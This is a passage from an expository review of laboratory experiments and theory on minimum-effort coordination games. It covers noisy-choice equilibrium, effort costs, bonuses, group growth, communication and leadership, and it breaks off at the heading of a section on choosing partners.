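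A later evolutionary model has the same threshold for pairs. Li, Cong and Wang's *Stochastic evolutionary dynamics of minimum-effort coordination games* (2018) models a population in which everyone plays everyone else in pairs, and those who earn more leave more offspring. Offspring copy their parent's effort, apart from occasional mutants who choose at random. If mutations are rare, the most common effort is the highest one when the cost ratio is below one half and the lowest one when it is above. If mutations are frequent, the most common effort moves toward an intermediate value, equal to one minus the cost ratio on a scale from 0 to 1. The derivation assumes that earnings have only a weak effect on reproduction. Li and colleagues also find that high effort can survive at a cost ratio above one half if people play only within their own sets, successful sets attract members, and migration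 is moderate, because high-effort players can then cluster together.

### Choosing with errors

The potential function on its own predicts that every group will end at the highest or lowest effort, but real choices are more scattered. In 1995 Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey proposed the quantal response equilibrium, which allows for errors. Kovach and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *The Focal Quantal Response Equilibrium*, describe its players as "better" responders rather than best responders. These players choose options with higher expected payoffs more often, but they don't always choose the best one. It is still an equilibrium because each player responds to how often the others actually choose each option, errors included.

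Anderson, Goeree and Holt (2001), in *Minimum-effort coordination games*, apply the most common version, the logit, to this game. With a list of possible efforts, it reads

probability of effort e = exp(π(e)/μ) ÷ the sum of exp(π(k)/μ) over all efforts k

Here exp is the exponential function, π(e) is the expected payoff from effort e, and μ measures the noise. Players almost always choose the effort with the highest expected payoff when μ is close to zero, and choose nearly at random when it is very large.

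The formula is easier to follow one step at a time. Let Q be the chance that all the other players choose k or more. Then

probability of k ÷ probability of k − 1 = exp((a × Q − b)/μ)

Suppose the payoffs are those of the 1990 experiment, the noise level is five cents, and each of the other players chooses 7 with probability 0.90. With one partner, Q, the probability that all the others choose 7, is 0.90, and a player is about five times as likely to choose 7 as 6. With fourteen others, Q is 0.23, and the player is only about a third as likely to choose 7 as 6. But if every player in the larger group responds this way, each chooses 7 with probability below 0.90, so Q falls. High efforts then become rarer still, and this continues until everyone's behavior is consistent with everyone else's.

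A higher effort cost also lowers effort, because it makes every step up less attractive. Anderson and colleagues prove that the game has exactly one logit equilibrium, whereas ordinary equilibrium theory allows many outcomes. Efforts in the logit equilibrium fall when effort costs more or when the group is larger.

When players can choose any effort on a continuous scale, the formula also shows where choices should bunch. If the most common effort lies between the two ends of the scale, the share of choices above it is (b/a)^(1/(n − 1)), which is the confidence threshold from the single-round game. For a pair, that share is one quarter when the cost ratio is one quarter, and three quarters when the ratio is three quarters. In a group of fifteen with a cost ratio of one half, the share is 95 percent, so the most common effort is close to the lowest that anybody chooses, and higher efforts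 become less common.

The equilibrium also maximises stochastic potential, which is the average value of V plus μ times a measure of how spread out the choices are. As the noise vanishes, only V matters, and the prediction returns to the top or bottom of the scale. Players do not need to know any of this to reach the equilibrium. In the model from *Noisy Directional Learning and the Logit Equilibrium* (Anderson, Goeree and Holt, 2004), they only shift their efforts toward higher payoffs, with random errors, and the population settles into the same pattern.

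### Two costs, same equilibria

Goeree and Holt tested these ideas by changing only the cost of effort. They ran six sessions at the University of Virginia, each with ten students who were paired at random in each of ten rounds. Players could choose any effort from 110 to 170, including fractions, and earned one cent per unit of the lower effort in their pair, minus the cost of their own effort. A unit of effort cost a quarter of a cent in three sessions and three quarters of a cent in the other three.

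At the low cost, two players who both chose an effort of 170 earned 127.5 cents each, and two who both chose 110 earned 82.5 cents each. A player who chose 170 when the partner chose 110 earned 67.5 cents. At the high cost, players earned 42.5 cents each if both chose 170 and 27.5 cents each if both chose 110, but a player who chose 170 lost 17.5 cents if the partner chose 110. At both costs, any effort level was an equilibrium if both players chose it.

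In the first round, the cost of effort had no detectable effect. Choices spanned the whole range and averaged near the midpoint of 140. By the fifth round, choices in the low-cost and high-cost sessions had clearly separated, and in the last three rounds every low-cost choice was above 140 and nearly all high-cost choices were below it. This is strong evidence against theories in which players simply copy others or match the previous round's minimum.

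The economists then estimated the noise level from the last three rounds of these sessions and used that estimate, 7.4, to predict results in new games with groups of three. In some of these games, payoffs depended on the group's median effort instead of its minimum, and players still paid for their own effort.

| Game | Cost ratio | Predicted average effort | Observed in the final rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
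| Pairs, minimum | 1/4 | 154 | 159 |
| Pairs, minimum | 3/4 | 126 | 126 |
| Threes, minimum | 1/10 | 154 | Stuck at the top, 170 |
| Threes, minimum | 1/2 | 129 | Close to 129 |
| Threes, median | 0.1 | 150 | 157 |
| Threes, median | 0.4 | 140 | 136 and 138 |
| Threes, median | 0.6 | 130 | 113 |

The close match for pairs is weaker evidence than it looks, because the noise level was estimated from those same choices. The three-player games are a real test, and the theory predicted the direction correctly each time, including the rise in effort in a group of three when the cost of effort was low. This supports the idea that groups of three don't behave in a fundamentally different way from pairs. But the evidence is thin, since each of these games had only one session, except the median game with the middle effort cost, which had two. When the predictions were far off, players had moved closer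 to the top or bottom of the range than expected. In the group that reached 170, the errors had stopped, so the noise level evidently does not stay constant as people settle.

Because the theory has only one equilibrium for a given set of rules, it also cannot explain why sessions with the same rules ended at different average efforts. One high-cost session averaged 112 in the last rounds, and another averaged 135. The session that averaged 112 had started with more extreme choices than the others, and Goeree and Holt suspect that this made its players more pessimistic. Longer sessions would probably not have removed the differences, since in two twenty-round sessions the averages stopped moving toward the extremes after six or seven rounds.

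It is also hard to say how much of the cost effect is due to errors. A player who makes no mistakes but thinks the partner is equally likely to choose anything from 110 to 170 should choose 155 at the low cost and 125 at the high cost, almost exactly the averages that the noisy theory predicts. But players' first choices did not differ by cost, so they had not made this calculation at the start, and they seem to have learned the effect of cost by losing money.

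### Five costs in groups of four

*Comparative Statics of the Minimum-Effort Coordination Game* (Myung and Romero, 2013) tested five effort costs, because an experiment with only two cannot show where behavior changes. Sixty people at the University of California, Los Angeles, played five blocks of fifteen rounds in groups of four, with new groups for each block. Efforts ran from 1 to 7, and each unit of the group's minimum effort earned 1,000 francs, the experiment's currency.

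| Cost per unit of effort | nb/a | Average effort, last five rounds | Average earnings per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.20 | 4.92 | 9,791 |
| 500 | 2.00 | 4.46 | 7,489 |
| 900 | 3.60 | 1.19 | 5,653 |
| 950 | 3.80 | 1.26 | 5,560 |
| 990 | 3.96 | 1.06 | 5,650 |

Effort fell as the cost rose, as the theories of potential and noise predict. But for a group of four, the potential function puts the dividing line between high and low effort at 250 francs, so groups that paid 500 should have fallen to the lowest effort like the others. They averaged 4.46 instead, and still averaged 3.51 in the last three of the five games, when players had more experience. One likely reason is that the theories describe people who consider only the present round, while these groups stayed together, so a player could hope to encourage the others by choosing high effort.

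Groups also settled faster when effort cost more. In the first five rounds, about 47 percent of players were making their best reply at the two lowest costs, against 75 percent at the highest. By the last five rounds, the share at the two lowest costs was about 87 percent, so most of those groups had apparently settled, but at different efforts. Myung and Romero conclude that these groups did not converge because efforts stayed widely spread. That conclusion is too strong, since their measure pools all the groups and can show a wide spread even when each group has settled.

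Players settled faster at a cost of 990 than at 950, so they wasted less effort above the minimum and earned 90 francs more per round. If everyone had chosen 1, each player would have earned 40 francs less at the higher cost. Myung and Romero had predicted that earnings would rise at very high costs, and had used computer simulations to help choose the costs. The evidence is weak because the difference was clear only in the first five rounds among experienced players, and the statistical tests treat people in the same group as independent even though they shared a minimum. Players did far better at the low costs.

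### Not knowing what effort costs the others

In all these experiments the players knew one another's costs, but outside the laboratory people often don't. A little uncertainty of this kind does not rule out good outcomes. *Coordinating under incomplete information* (Asheim and Yoo, 2007) studies a minimum-effort game in which each player has a private type, drawn independently of the others' types, and shows that the game still has a highest and a lowest equilibrium. As the private information becomes less important, the range of equilibrium payoffs approaches that of the ordinary game.

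Li tested greater uncertainty about a partner's cost of effort in an undergraduate thesis. Eighty students played in pairs for ten rounds, choosing efforts from 40 to 60 in steps of five. A unit of effort cost either 0.15 or 0.65 of the reward. Some students knew their partner's cost, and others knew only that the two costs were equally likely.

When players have different costs, the potential function depends on the group's average cost, regardless of who knows the costs. Li therefore expected that keeping costs private would reduce effort at first but make no difference later. In the first round, private costs reduced effort only in pairs where both players had the high cost. By the tenth round, Li found no significant difference for any kind of pair. This is consistent with the prediction, but a study this small could easily miss a difference. All the high-cost pairs who knew each other's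 costs came from a single session and had heard of only one cost, while the students with private costs had heard of two. Li also asked about attitudes to risk, but these did not explain the lower first-round choices.

The thesis's results on effort levels fit the potential function less well. The function predicts that two players with the high cost will settle on the lowest effort, because twice 0.65 is more than 1. Yet the average effort of high-cost players stayed between 50 and 60, in the upper half of the range, and in high-cost pairs with private costs the most common choice in the tenth round was 50. A pilot with six students contradicted the prediction even more clearly. They could choose only 4 or 6, and although all of them had the high cost in the first game, they were all choosing 6 by the third round. Li thought the students had worked out the best joint outcome because this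 version was so simple. The partners also stayed together, as in Myung and Romero's groups.

### Numbers that stand out and players who see different things

People may also choose an effort because it stands out. Goeree and Holt picked the range from 110 to 170 partly to avoid prominent numbers such as 50 and 100, and kept 150 away from the midpoint. Such numbers have no role in their theory, but Goeree and Holt believe they can matter a good deal in coordination games. In the usual game with efforts from 1 to 7, both ends of the scale stand out, 1 as the safe choice and 7 as the best for everyone.

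Kovach and Tserenjigmid extend the noisy theory by giving focal options a bonus on top of their expected payoff, so players choose them more often than the payoffs alone would justify. The original theory has a known weakness in that it can struggle to explain behavior in several similar games with one fixed level of noise, and the bonus may help with this. But a researcher who is free to decide afterwards which options were focal can explain nearly anything. To address this, Kovach and Tserenjigmid derive the focal options from the payoffs, by picking those that a player is least likely to regret. They try this on other games, so whether it would pick 1, 7 or something in between in the minimum-effort game remains to be tested.

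Most of these theories also assume that every player has the same information and uses it in the same way. Arigapudi, Heller and Schreiber (2025) drop that assumption in *Heterogeneous Noise and Stable Miscoordination*. In their model, newcomers join a large population that plays a two-choice coordination game in random pairs. Each newcomer observes what a few people are doing, assumes that everyone else behaves in the same proportions, and chooses the best reply. A mixture of the two choices cannot last if all newcomers observe the same number of people, and more than one, but it often can if some observe a few people and others observe many.

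For example, in a stag hunt with a cost ratio of one quarter, high effort is the better choice if more than a quarter of the population chooses it. Suppose that 55 percent of newcomers look at two people, and the other 45 percent look at so many that they know the true share almost exactly. Newcomers who look at two people choose high effort if at least one of the two did. When 18 percent of the population chooses high effort, about 33 percent of these newcomers see an example of it. The well-informed newcomers see that 18 percent is too few and choose low effort. Since 33 percent of 55 percent is about 18 percent, the share stays at that level and returns there after a small disturbance. At any time, about three pairs in ten are mismatched, with one player choosing high effort and the other low.

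If everyone in this population looked at two people, they would all come to choose high effort. If everyone were well informed, high effort would fall to zero in a population where it started at 18 percent. The potential function would put everyone at high effort, because twice one quarter is less than 1.

Arigapudi and colleagues extend the result to games with more players and more choices, and find the same pattern in simulations of noisy choice. The result does not explain why effort collapsed in the 1990 groups, since everyone in them heard the same minimum after each round. It may apply better to a workplace or market with a steady flow of newcomers, some of whom rely on one or two stories about how hard other people work.

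## More rounds, better rewards and growing groups, 1998 to 2007

The theories suggest three ways to raise effort without letting players talk: raising the reward relative to the cost, starting with fewer people, and giving a group more time to earn back an early loss. Economists tried all three between 1998 and 2007, with mixed success.

### Longer games

A player who raises effort before the others do loses money now in the hope that they will follow. A longer game leaves more rounds in which to collect the gain. Gärtner, Östling and Tebbe analyze this in *Online Appendix for “Do We All Coordinate in the Long Run?”* for a population with two kinds of player. Both choose the same low effort in the first round. After that, one kind always matches the previous round's minimum, while the other chooses 7 for s rounds and then matches the minimum too.

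If everyone in the group is of the second kind, the group is at 7 from the second round to the end. If even one member is not, the others waste s rounds of extra effort. In a game of T rounds, holding out pays on average when

P × (a − b) × (T − 1) > (1 − P) × b × s

where P is the chance that all the other members hold out too. This is the single-round condition with the gain multiplied by the rounds that remain and the loss multiplied by the rounds of waiting. Multiplying a and b by the same number makes no difference, so on this account playing for larger sums should neither help nor hurt.

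In a group of eight with a cost ratio of one half, a player in a single-round game must be 91 percent sure that each of the others will choose high effort. If the player is willing to hold out for three rounds, the required confidence falls to 82 percent in a ten-round game, 71 percent with thirty rounds and 61 percent with ninety.

In *Time horizon and equilibrium selection in tacit coordination games*, Berninghaus and Ehrhart (1998) compared those three lengths at the University of Karlsruhe, using the same cost ratio and efforts from 1 to 9. They ran six groups of eight at each length. The table gives their results as Gärtner and colleagues report them. The last column shows how often the players who had set the minimum raised their effort in the next round.

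| Rounds | Groups that reached the efficient equilibrium | Lowest players who then raised their effort |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 of 6 | 48% |
| 30 | 3 of 6 | 68% |
| 90 | 5 of 6 | 62% |

Five of six large groups succeeded, but if the number of rounds had no effect, chance would still produce a split as lopsided as one against five about one time in twelve. Berninghaus and Ehrhart also kept the total stakes constant, so a round of the ten-round game paid nine times as much as a round of the ninety-round game. Perhaps players were more willing to experiment in the longer game because they had less money at stake in each round.

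Gärtner and colleagues separated the two explanations in an experiment in Copenhagen in 2013. They put 312 people into 78 groups of four, which played either 10 or 50 rounds for either low stakes or stakes five times as high. Neither more rounds nor higher stakes helped. Three of the 38 groups that played 10 rounds finished at the efficient equilibrium, as did four of the 40 that played 50. Four of the 36 low-stakes groups finished there, compared with three of the 42 high-stakes groups. The final minimum was 1 in 55 of the 78 groups.

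The economists chose a cost ratio of two thirds for the Copenhagen game to make coordination harder, because Danish students had done unusually well in an earlier experiment. But the Copenhagen groups were half the size of those in Karlsruhe. By the condition above, a three-round sacrifice in the fifty-round game required 48 percent confidence in each of the other players, less than in the longest Karlsruhe game. The higher cost therefore doesn't explain why the Copenhagen groups did so much worse.

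Players in the two experiments began at similar effort levels but reacted differently to the first results. In Copenhagen, the players who had set the minimum raised their effort only 8 to 24 percent of the time. The gap between the experiments was already wide in the ten-round games, so something besides the number of rounds must have differed. One possible cause is a rule in Karlsruhe that repeated a player's last choice if time ran out, since players had only ten seconds per round in the longest game. The rule could have kept high efforts high, but it can't explain why the players with the lowest effort raised it, because that took a deliberate choice.

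More rounds make a sacrifice more worthwhile, but someone still has to make it. Hardly any of the Copenhagen players did, and few said afterwards that they had tried to raise their effort. Gärtner and colleagues also cite a 2018 experiment by Leng and colleagues, in which players could revise their effort every 0.3 seconds for a minute at a time. Those groups did no better than groups that chose once per round.

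### A bigger bonus

Brandts and Cooper (2004), in *A Change Would Do You Good*, began with groups that were already in the low-effort trap. They told groups of four students, in Barcelona and Cleveland, that they were employees of a firm. Each employee chose how many hours out of forty to spend on one of two tasks, in steps of ten, and earned

payoff = 200 − 5 × (own effort) + B × (group minimum)

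in units worth a fifth of a cent. B is the bonus, which plays the part of a. It was 6 for the first ten rounds. Most groups then got a bonus of 8, 10 or 14 for the next ten.

| Bonus | Cost ratio | Confidence needed in each of the other three | nb/a |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.83 | 0.94 | 3.3 |
| 8 | 0.63 | 0.85 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.79 | 2.0 |
| 14 | 0.36 | 0.71 | 1.4 |

(Brandts and Cooper give 76 percent for the highest bonus, but their payoffs imply 71.) A higher bonus makes the gamble less daunting, but nb/a stays above 1 in every row, so the potential function would predict the lowest effort at all four bonuses.

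As intended, the opening bonus led to low effort. Average effort fell from 21 to 8 over the first ten rounds, and 45 of the 58 groups ended them with a minimum of zero. Then 38 of these failing groups got a higher bonus. Ten rounds later, 15 of the 38 had all four members at 40, another 12 had partly recovered, and 11 were still at zero. In ten control groups, the experimenters stopped the game in the same way but announced that the bonus would stay at 6. Average effort in those groups jumped but fell back within five rounds, and the minimum never changed. The recovery evidently required a higher bonus, not just a restart.

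The size of the increase did not seem to matter. At a bonus of 14, seven of 24 failing groups reached full effort, compared with eight of 14 at the two smaller bonuses. With so few groups, the largest bonus may have done worse by chance, but any large advantage should have been visible. The published version, Brandts and Cooper (2006), also concludes that large increases have no more impact than small ones.

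Brandts and Cooper think the bonus works mainly as a signal, because an announced increase gives everyone in a failing group the same moment to raise their effort. In each of the 38 groups, at least one member responded by raising effort two levels or more. The more members who did so, the higher the minimum tended to be ten rounds later. Cautious members often followed once they saw others raise their effort. The standard models of learning and noisy choice did not reproduce the recovery, because the simulated players who kept their effort low at first continued to do so, which led the others to lower theirs again.

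Such a signal probably works only if the players see one another respond. Brandts and Cooper showed each player all four efforts, without names, after every round. In a related experiment of theirs, groups recovered much less often when players saw only the minimum, as most players did in 1990.

### Taking the bonus away

An employer would like to stop paying the higher bonus once effort has risen. After ten rounds with the bonus at 14, Brandts and Cooper cut it in 19 groups. Average minimum effort rose in the groups whose bonus was cut to 10. In the ten groups whose bonus went back to 6, average minimum effort fell sharply but stayed above its level in the opening rounds.

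Eight of those ten groups had been above zero before the cut. Two of the eight stayed at full effort throughout. In each of the other six, at least one member cut back immediately. Two of the six recovered because the remaining members held steady, and four settled lower because others followed the first one down. Half of the eight groups therefore kept or regained their earlier effort, at a cost ratio that had trapped most groups at the start. Brandts and Cooper call a temporary bonus "shock therapy" with permanent benefits, which seems a little generous given that the other half did not recover.

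Hamman, Rick and Weber (2007), in *Solving coordination failure with "all-or-none" group-level incentives*, found a less lasting benefit. They also let groups fall to low effort first, but then added flat rewards or penalties that depended on the group's outcome. Both substantial and nominal sums worked while they were in force, but the groups tended to return to low effort afterwards. The two experiments' results differ less than their summaries suggest, since Brandts and Cooper's groups also lost much of their recovery when the bonus returned fully to its old level.

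The effect of a higher bonus can depend on who receives it. In *Coordination with Endogenous Contracts*, Cooper, Ioannou and Qi (2017) had groups of four play ten rounds at a bonus of 6, then formed new groups and moved half the players to a bonus of 10 with lower fixed pay. The higher bonus raised effort almost twice as much when a market mechanism assigned it as when chance did. The researchers attribute 73 percent of the difference to selection, because the players who got the higher bonus through the market were already more optimistic about high effort.

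They checked this by predicting which contract each player would have ended up with and then assigning the opposite one. The optimistic players, who now had the lower bonus, chose higher effort than the pessimistic players, even though their cost ratio was 0.83 and the pessimists' was 0.50. But selection did not raise effort overall, because pessimists who ended up with the lower bonus through the market did worse than players assigned to it at random.

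### Starting with two and adding people

Weber (2006), in *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups*, kept the payoffs the same but changed how groups form. Few firms start with a large staff, and a group might likewise start as a pair, reach high effort, and maintain it as others join.

Each of Weber's sessions had twelve students and used the 1990 payoffs, with each payoff reduced by forty cents. In five control sessions, all twelve played from the start, and the minimum fell to 1 every time. In the other twelve sessions, only two students played at first. The rest joined over 22 rounds, almost always one at a time, on a schedule that everyone had seen in advance.

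In nine of these sessions, the future members sat in the room and watched the experimenter write each round's minimum on the board. In the other three, they waited elsewhere and joined without knowing what had happened. The table shows each group's minimum in its fourth round at full size.

| How the group formed | Minimum in each session |
|---|---|
| Twelve from the start | 1, 1, 1, 1, 4 |
| Grown, newcomers saw the record | 1, 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 5, 7, 7 |
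| Grown, newcomers did not see it | 1, 1, 1 |

Three of the nine groups with informed newcomers were still at 7 when they reached twelve members and stayed there for at least two rounds, though one had slipped to 4 by the fourth round. No control group reached 7 in any round. But three of the nine had dropped to 1 by the time they reached twelve, and a fourth dropped soon afterwards. Members of a session share a history, so each session should count as one observation. On that basis, the advantage over the control groups is only suggestive, with a p-value of about 0.1.

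Starting with a small group and adding members reduces the number of people each player has to trust without evidence. At a cost ratio of one half, a player who starts in a group of twelve must be about 94 percent sure that each of eleven strangers will choose 7 for full effort to be worthwhile. If the group has instead grown to eleven at full effort, a player has already watched the other ten choose 7 round after round. A player who assumes they will continue needs to be only 50 percent sure of the newcomer, as in a pair.

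A newcomer is likely enough to choose 7 only if they know the record, because a row of 7s gives them good reason to choose 7 too. Without it, they are in the position of first-round players, whose choices vary widely. In every session without the record, at least six of the ten newcomers chose less than 7 on their first turn. An incumbent who expects this does better to choose less than 7 as well, even if they fully trust the other incumbents. In all three groups, the minimum had fallen below 7 by the time there were four members and to 1 by the time there were eight.

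The incumbents also have to know that the newcomer knows the record. Weber considered telling newcomers the record in private messages, which would have kept everyone anonymous, but decided against it because players could not have been sure they all had the same information. An orientation programme for new staff may provide some of this shared knowledge if existing staff know what it covers.

Even informed newcomers unsettled a group. Across all the growing sessions, the minimum fell 34 times, 24 of them in a round when somebody joined. One group seemed to learn that the minimum dropped by one whenever the group grew, and several members began lowering their effort in advance. In a companion experiment, Weber let four participants, acting as managers, decide how fast to add people. All four added people too fast, and the minimum fell. Two of them started again more slowly and reached groups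 of twelve with minimums of 6 and 7, which suggests that waiting for a group to settle may work better than a fixed schedule.

In a later experiment, *Efficient Large-Size Coordination via Voluntary Group Formation*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2017) let groups manage their own growth. Groups could merge, members could leave, and larger groups could earn more. Large, efficient groups came to dominate most of the experimental communities. They usually formed around a small founding group that kept choosing the maximum even when the minimum fell.

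### Raising the stakes in steps

A group can also keep the same members and start with a smaller task. In *One Step at a Time*, Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2020) studied a weakest-link game in which each member chose whether to contribute a set amount. Some groups faced a high amount from the start, some jumped to it after a few rounds at a low one, and some climbed to it gradually. The groups that climbed gradually coordinated best once the amount was high.

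If the cost and the reward grow together, this remedy leaves the cost ratio, group size and length of the game unchanged. It reduces what members stand to lose while they are still learning about one another. Each success is also a good guide to the next round, because the stakes rise only a little. In the 1990 experiment, by contrast, players went from free effort back to the full cost in one step.

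Gradual steps can only build on early success, though, and low stakes did not produce it in Copenhagen. Players there changed their effort more often when the stakes were low, but they coordinated no better. The simpler choice may partly explain the difference, because players who can only contribute or not cannot lower their effort step by step.

### Large groups that have already failed

Devetag and Ortmann surveyed the experiments in 2007 and concluded that there are many ways to engineer success. That seems fair for groups of three or four, where a modest bonus was often enough, but there is much less evidence of success in large groups. Weber collected results from earlier experiments with seven effort levels and compared the minimum in the fifth round. It was 7 in 86 percent of pairs and 18 percent of groups of three, but in none of the ten groups of six. All fourteen groups of eight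 or more had a minimum of 1.

The main successes up to 2007 among large groups whose members could not talk were the groups of eight in Karlsruhe and Weber's grown groups of twelve. Gärtner and colleagues knew of no replication of the Karlsruhe result, and their own attempt to replicate it with smaller groups failed. Weber's method prevents a large group from failing, but he notes that it does not help a group that is already large and stuck at low effort.

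Brandts and Cooper raised effort in failing groups, but each group had only four members. In a group of fifteen, even their highest bonus would require a player to be 93 percent sure that each of the others would choose high effort before it made sense to do the same. Their lowest bonus required almost exactly that confidence in a group of four, and most groups given it fell to zero effort.

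## Talk, leaders, competition, partner choice and punishment

Besides choosing how hard to work, members of a real team can compete with a rival team, tell one another their plans, go first, and refuse to work with someone or punish them. Since about 2002, experimenters have added these options to the minimum-effort game, and one option brought groups of 24 to the highest effort.

### Competition

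Competition between groups can make low effort risky. Suppose two groups play the 1990 game, only the group with the higher minimum gets paid, and a tie pays both groups half. Instead of a guaranteed $0.70, a player who chooses 1 then earns $0.35 if the other group's minimum is also 1, and nothing if it is higher. One member still can't raise the group's minimum alone, which remains the main obstacle.

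Gary Bornstein, Uri Gneezy and Rosemarie Nagel tested the effect of competition between groups in an experiment published in 2002. *Efficient Coordination in Weakest-Link Games* (Riedl, Rohde and Strobel, 2011) reports that groups that had to outperform each other were more likely to reach the better equilibria.

*Within-Team Competition in the Minimum Effort Coordination Game* (Fatas, Neugebauer and Perote, 2006) studies competition among members of the same team. A hypothetical example shows how such competition could raise effort. Four players use the 1990 payoffs, and whoever chooses the highest effort gets an extra fifteen cents, split equally in a tie. If all four are at 1, a player who moves up to 2 pays ten cents more for effort but wins the whole prize instead of a quarter of it, and so gains about a cent. Without the prize, the same move loses ten cents. With it, 7 is the only effort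 level all four can share without any of them gaining by changing their own effort. But the team can still get stuck with one member at 2, who collects the prize, and three at 1, who would lose money by raising their effort to compete for it.

### Announcements

Economists call messages cheap talk if they cost nothing and bind no one. Such messages work well in pairs. Russell Cooper and three colleagues tried them in a stag hunt in 1992. *The effects of costless pre-play communication* (Blume and Ortmann, 2007) reports that messages from one player made the better equilibrium somewhat more common, and messages from both players guaranteed it.

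Blume and Ortmann then tested talk in groups of nine, with the 1990 payoffs and eight rounds. Before each round, every player sent a number from 1 to 7 to indicate the effort they planned. They saw how many players had sent each number, then chose their actual effort. Eight groups played this way at the University of Pittsburgh, and four played without messages.

Players have good reason to believe a promise of high effort in this game, because a speaker who expects to be believed does best by keeping it. A player who announces 7 and expects the others to respond by choosing 7 expects to earn $1.30 by choosing 7, $1.20 by choosing 6 and $0.70 by choosing 1. Game theorists call such a message self-committing. A promise to contribute in a public goods game is not self-committing, because a player who had convinced the others would earn more by giving nothing.

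Robert Aumann objected in 1990 that credibility requires a harder test, which is that the speaker should want others to believe a message only if it is true. A promise of high effort fails this test if the speaker gains from other people's high effort regardless of what the speaker intends to do, and the listener can then reply, as Blume and Ortmann put it, "You would have said that anyway."

The objection does apply to some players in the minimum-effort game. Someone who secretly plans to choose 4 earns $1.00 if all the others choose at least 4, but only $0.60 if one of them chooses 2, and so has good reason to announce 7. A player who plans to choose 1 earns $0.70 whatever the others do, and so gains nothing by misleading them. But this player also loses nothing by making a false promise, so the listeners can't rule it out.

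In the experiment, players' efforts frequently matched their messages, and talk made it easier for groups to reach the efficient equilibrium. This fits the view that people want to keep a promise they expect others to believe. But the nine messages did not all agree. Blume and Ortmann suggest that the risk of high effort, together with Aumann's objection, may explain why.

Chaudhuri and Paichayontvijit, in *Credible Assignments and Performance Bonuses in the Minimum Effort Coordination Game*, take a gloomier view of the same results. They conclude that players still found it difficult to coordinate, because only one of the eight groups chose 7 in every round. That standard is demanding, since a group must make 72 choices of 7 without a slip. Still, messages have to be very convincing, because a player in a group of nine needs to be about 92 percent sure that each of the others will choose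 7 before 7 beats the safe choice. Honesty can even hurt, because if one player announces 3 and the others believe it, their best reply is also 3.

Theory gives some reason to expect talk to help. In *When Does Communication Improve Coordination?*, Ellingsen and Östling model people who think only a limited number of steps ahead about what others will do. They find that talk helps when players have a common interest, each benefits from the others' higher efforts, and those efforts make their own more worthwhile. The minimum-effort game broadly fits this description. They also find that any kind of talk makes coordination worse in some other games.

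Stronger promises should help if groups fail to coordinate partly because players doubt each other's honesty. In *Coordination with Communication under Oath*, Jacquemet, Luchini and colleagues (2015) asked players to sign a voluntary oath to tell the truth before exchanging messages in a classic coordination game. Coordination rose by nearly 50 percent, senders were more truthful, and receivers trusted their messages more.

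Avoyan and Ramos (2023), in *A Road to Efficiency through Communication and Commitment*, let players in the minimum-effort game gradually commit to what they said as they communicated. In theory, this leaves only the efficient outcome. In the laboratory, it raised players' earnings significantly and worked better than several kinds of non-binding talk. Non-binding talk probably falls short partly because people can still change their minds.

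### Recommendations that everyone hears

Advice can also come from someone outside the group. Chaudhuri and Paichayontvijit ran the game at the University of Auckland with five-player groups, seven effort levels and a cost ratio of one half. After five ordinary rounds, the researchers recommended the highest effort and explained that everyone would earn the most if all five followed the advice. Some players got this message only on paper and knew everyone had the same sheet. Others also heard an experimenter read it aloud.

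In groups that stayed together, the message worked much better when it was also read aloud. The eight groups that received it only on paper reached the highest minimum in 56 percent of the remaining rounds. In the seven groups that also heard it, every member chose the highest effort in all nine rounds from the second round after the announcement to the end.

The two versions contained the same advice, so the difference probably lies in whether players thought the others had taken it in. A player who gets the advice on paper may wonder whether everyone else has read it. After a public reading, each player knows that the others have heard it and that they know everyone else has too. An earlier experiment by Chaudhuri, Andrew Schotter and Barry Sopher had a similar result. Groups of eight left written advice for later groups, which reached the efficient outcome only when every new member received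 all the advice and heard it read aloud.

The recommendation did not solve the problem when Chaudhuri and Paichayontvijit reshuffled the groups every round. These players had also started out worse. By the fifth round, half of the reshuffled groups had fallen to the lowest minimum, compared with about one in seven of the fixed groups. They recovered only when the experimenters announced a 50-cent bonus for each player, on top of the usual 85 cents, in any round when all five chose the highest effort. By the single-round calculation, the bonus lowers the confidence a player needs in each of the other four from 84 to 72 percent.

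Talk can also help a group that has already settled on low effort. In a 2007 experiment, Brandts and Cooper gave the manager of a four-worker firm two ways to raise effort, a bonus and direct messages to the workers. According to Chaudhuri and Paichayontvijit, both helped, but the messages worked better.

### Leaders who go first

A leader can act first instead of making a promise. Cartwright, Gillet and Van Vugt (2013), in *Leadership by Example in the Weak-Link Game*, tested this at the University of Kent with groups of four and the 1990 payoffs, paid in pounds. One player chose an effort, and the other three saw it before making their own choices simultaneously. In some groups chance picked the leader, and in others the first person to choose became the leader. After each round, players learned only the group minimum.

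In a group of four, a leader who chooses 7 makes the followers' decision easier, because each follower then faces only two unknown choices. At these payoffs, a follower needs to be 71 percent sure that each of those two people will choose 7. Without a leader, a player needs to be 79 percent sure of each of three people. The leader still has to guess what three people will do.

| Group | Average earnings per round | Average earnings in round 10 |
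|---|---|---|
| Four players, no leader | £0.69 | £0.69 |
| Four players, leader picked by chance | £0.74 | £0.83 |
| Four players, volunteer leader | £0.80 | £0.86 |
| Three players, no leader | £0.87 | £0.89 |

Leadership helped, but groups of four with a leader still did no better than groups of three. Followers were not the main reason, since they chose 5.5 on average when a leader chose 7, compared with 3.0 in groups of four without a leader and 4.2 in groups of three. This pattern held even in the first round, before the groups had any history, though in later rounds leaders may have chosen 7 mostly in groups that were already doing well.

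Followers responded to leaders even in groups that had already failed. Of the 37 groups that had a leader and whose minimum had been 1 at some point, 12 later reached a minimum of 5 or more. No group without a leader recovered to that level. But followers tended to choose slightly less than the leader, and in some groups the minimum stayed at 1 even though the leader chose 7 several times.

Cartwright and colleagues attribute the modest overall result mainly to the leaders, who chose 7 in only about a third of the rounds. Leaders had little to gain from choosing 7, which earned them about £0.73 on average, compared with the £0.70 they could have had for certain by choosing 1. Their followers earned about £0.88 when they did. Someone who believes in leading by example may therefore prefer to let another person do it, which could explain why volunteers did not do significantly better than leaders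 picked at random.

Leaders in larger groups have had mixed results. In a 2001 experiment by Roberto Weber and three colleagues, a leader read out a prepared statement after the second round to encourage high effort. This worked in pairs but not in groups of ten. In a later study by Coelho, Danilov and Irlenbusch, the experimenters used a test score to choose one player in each group of ten to lead by example in every round. High effort lasted if everyone could see the minimum from earlier rounds but declined otherwise.

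### Choosing partners

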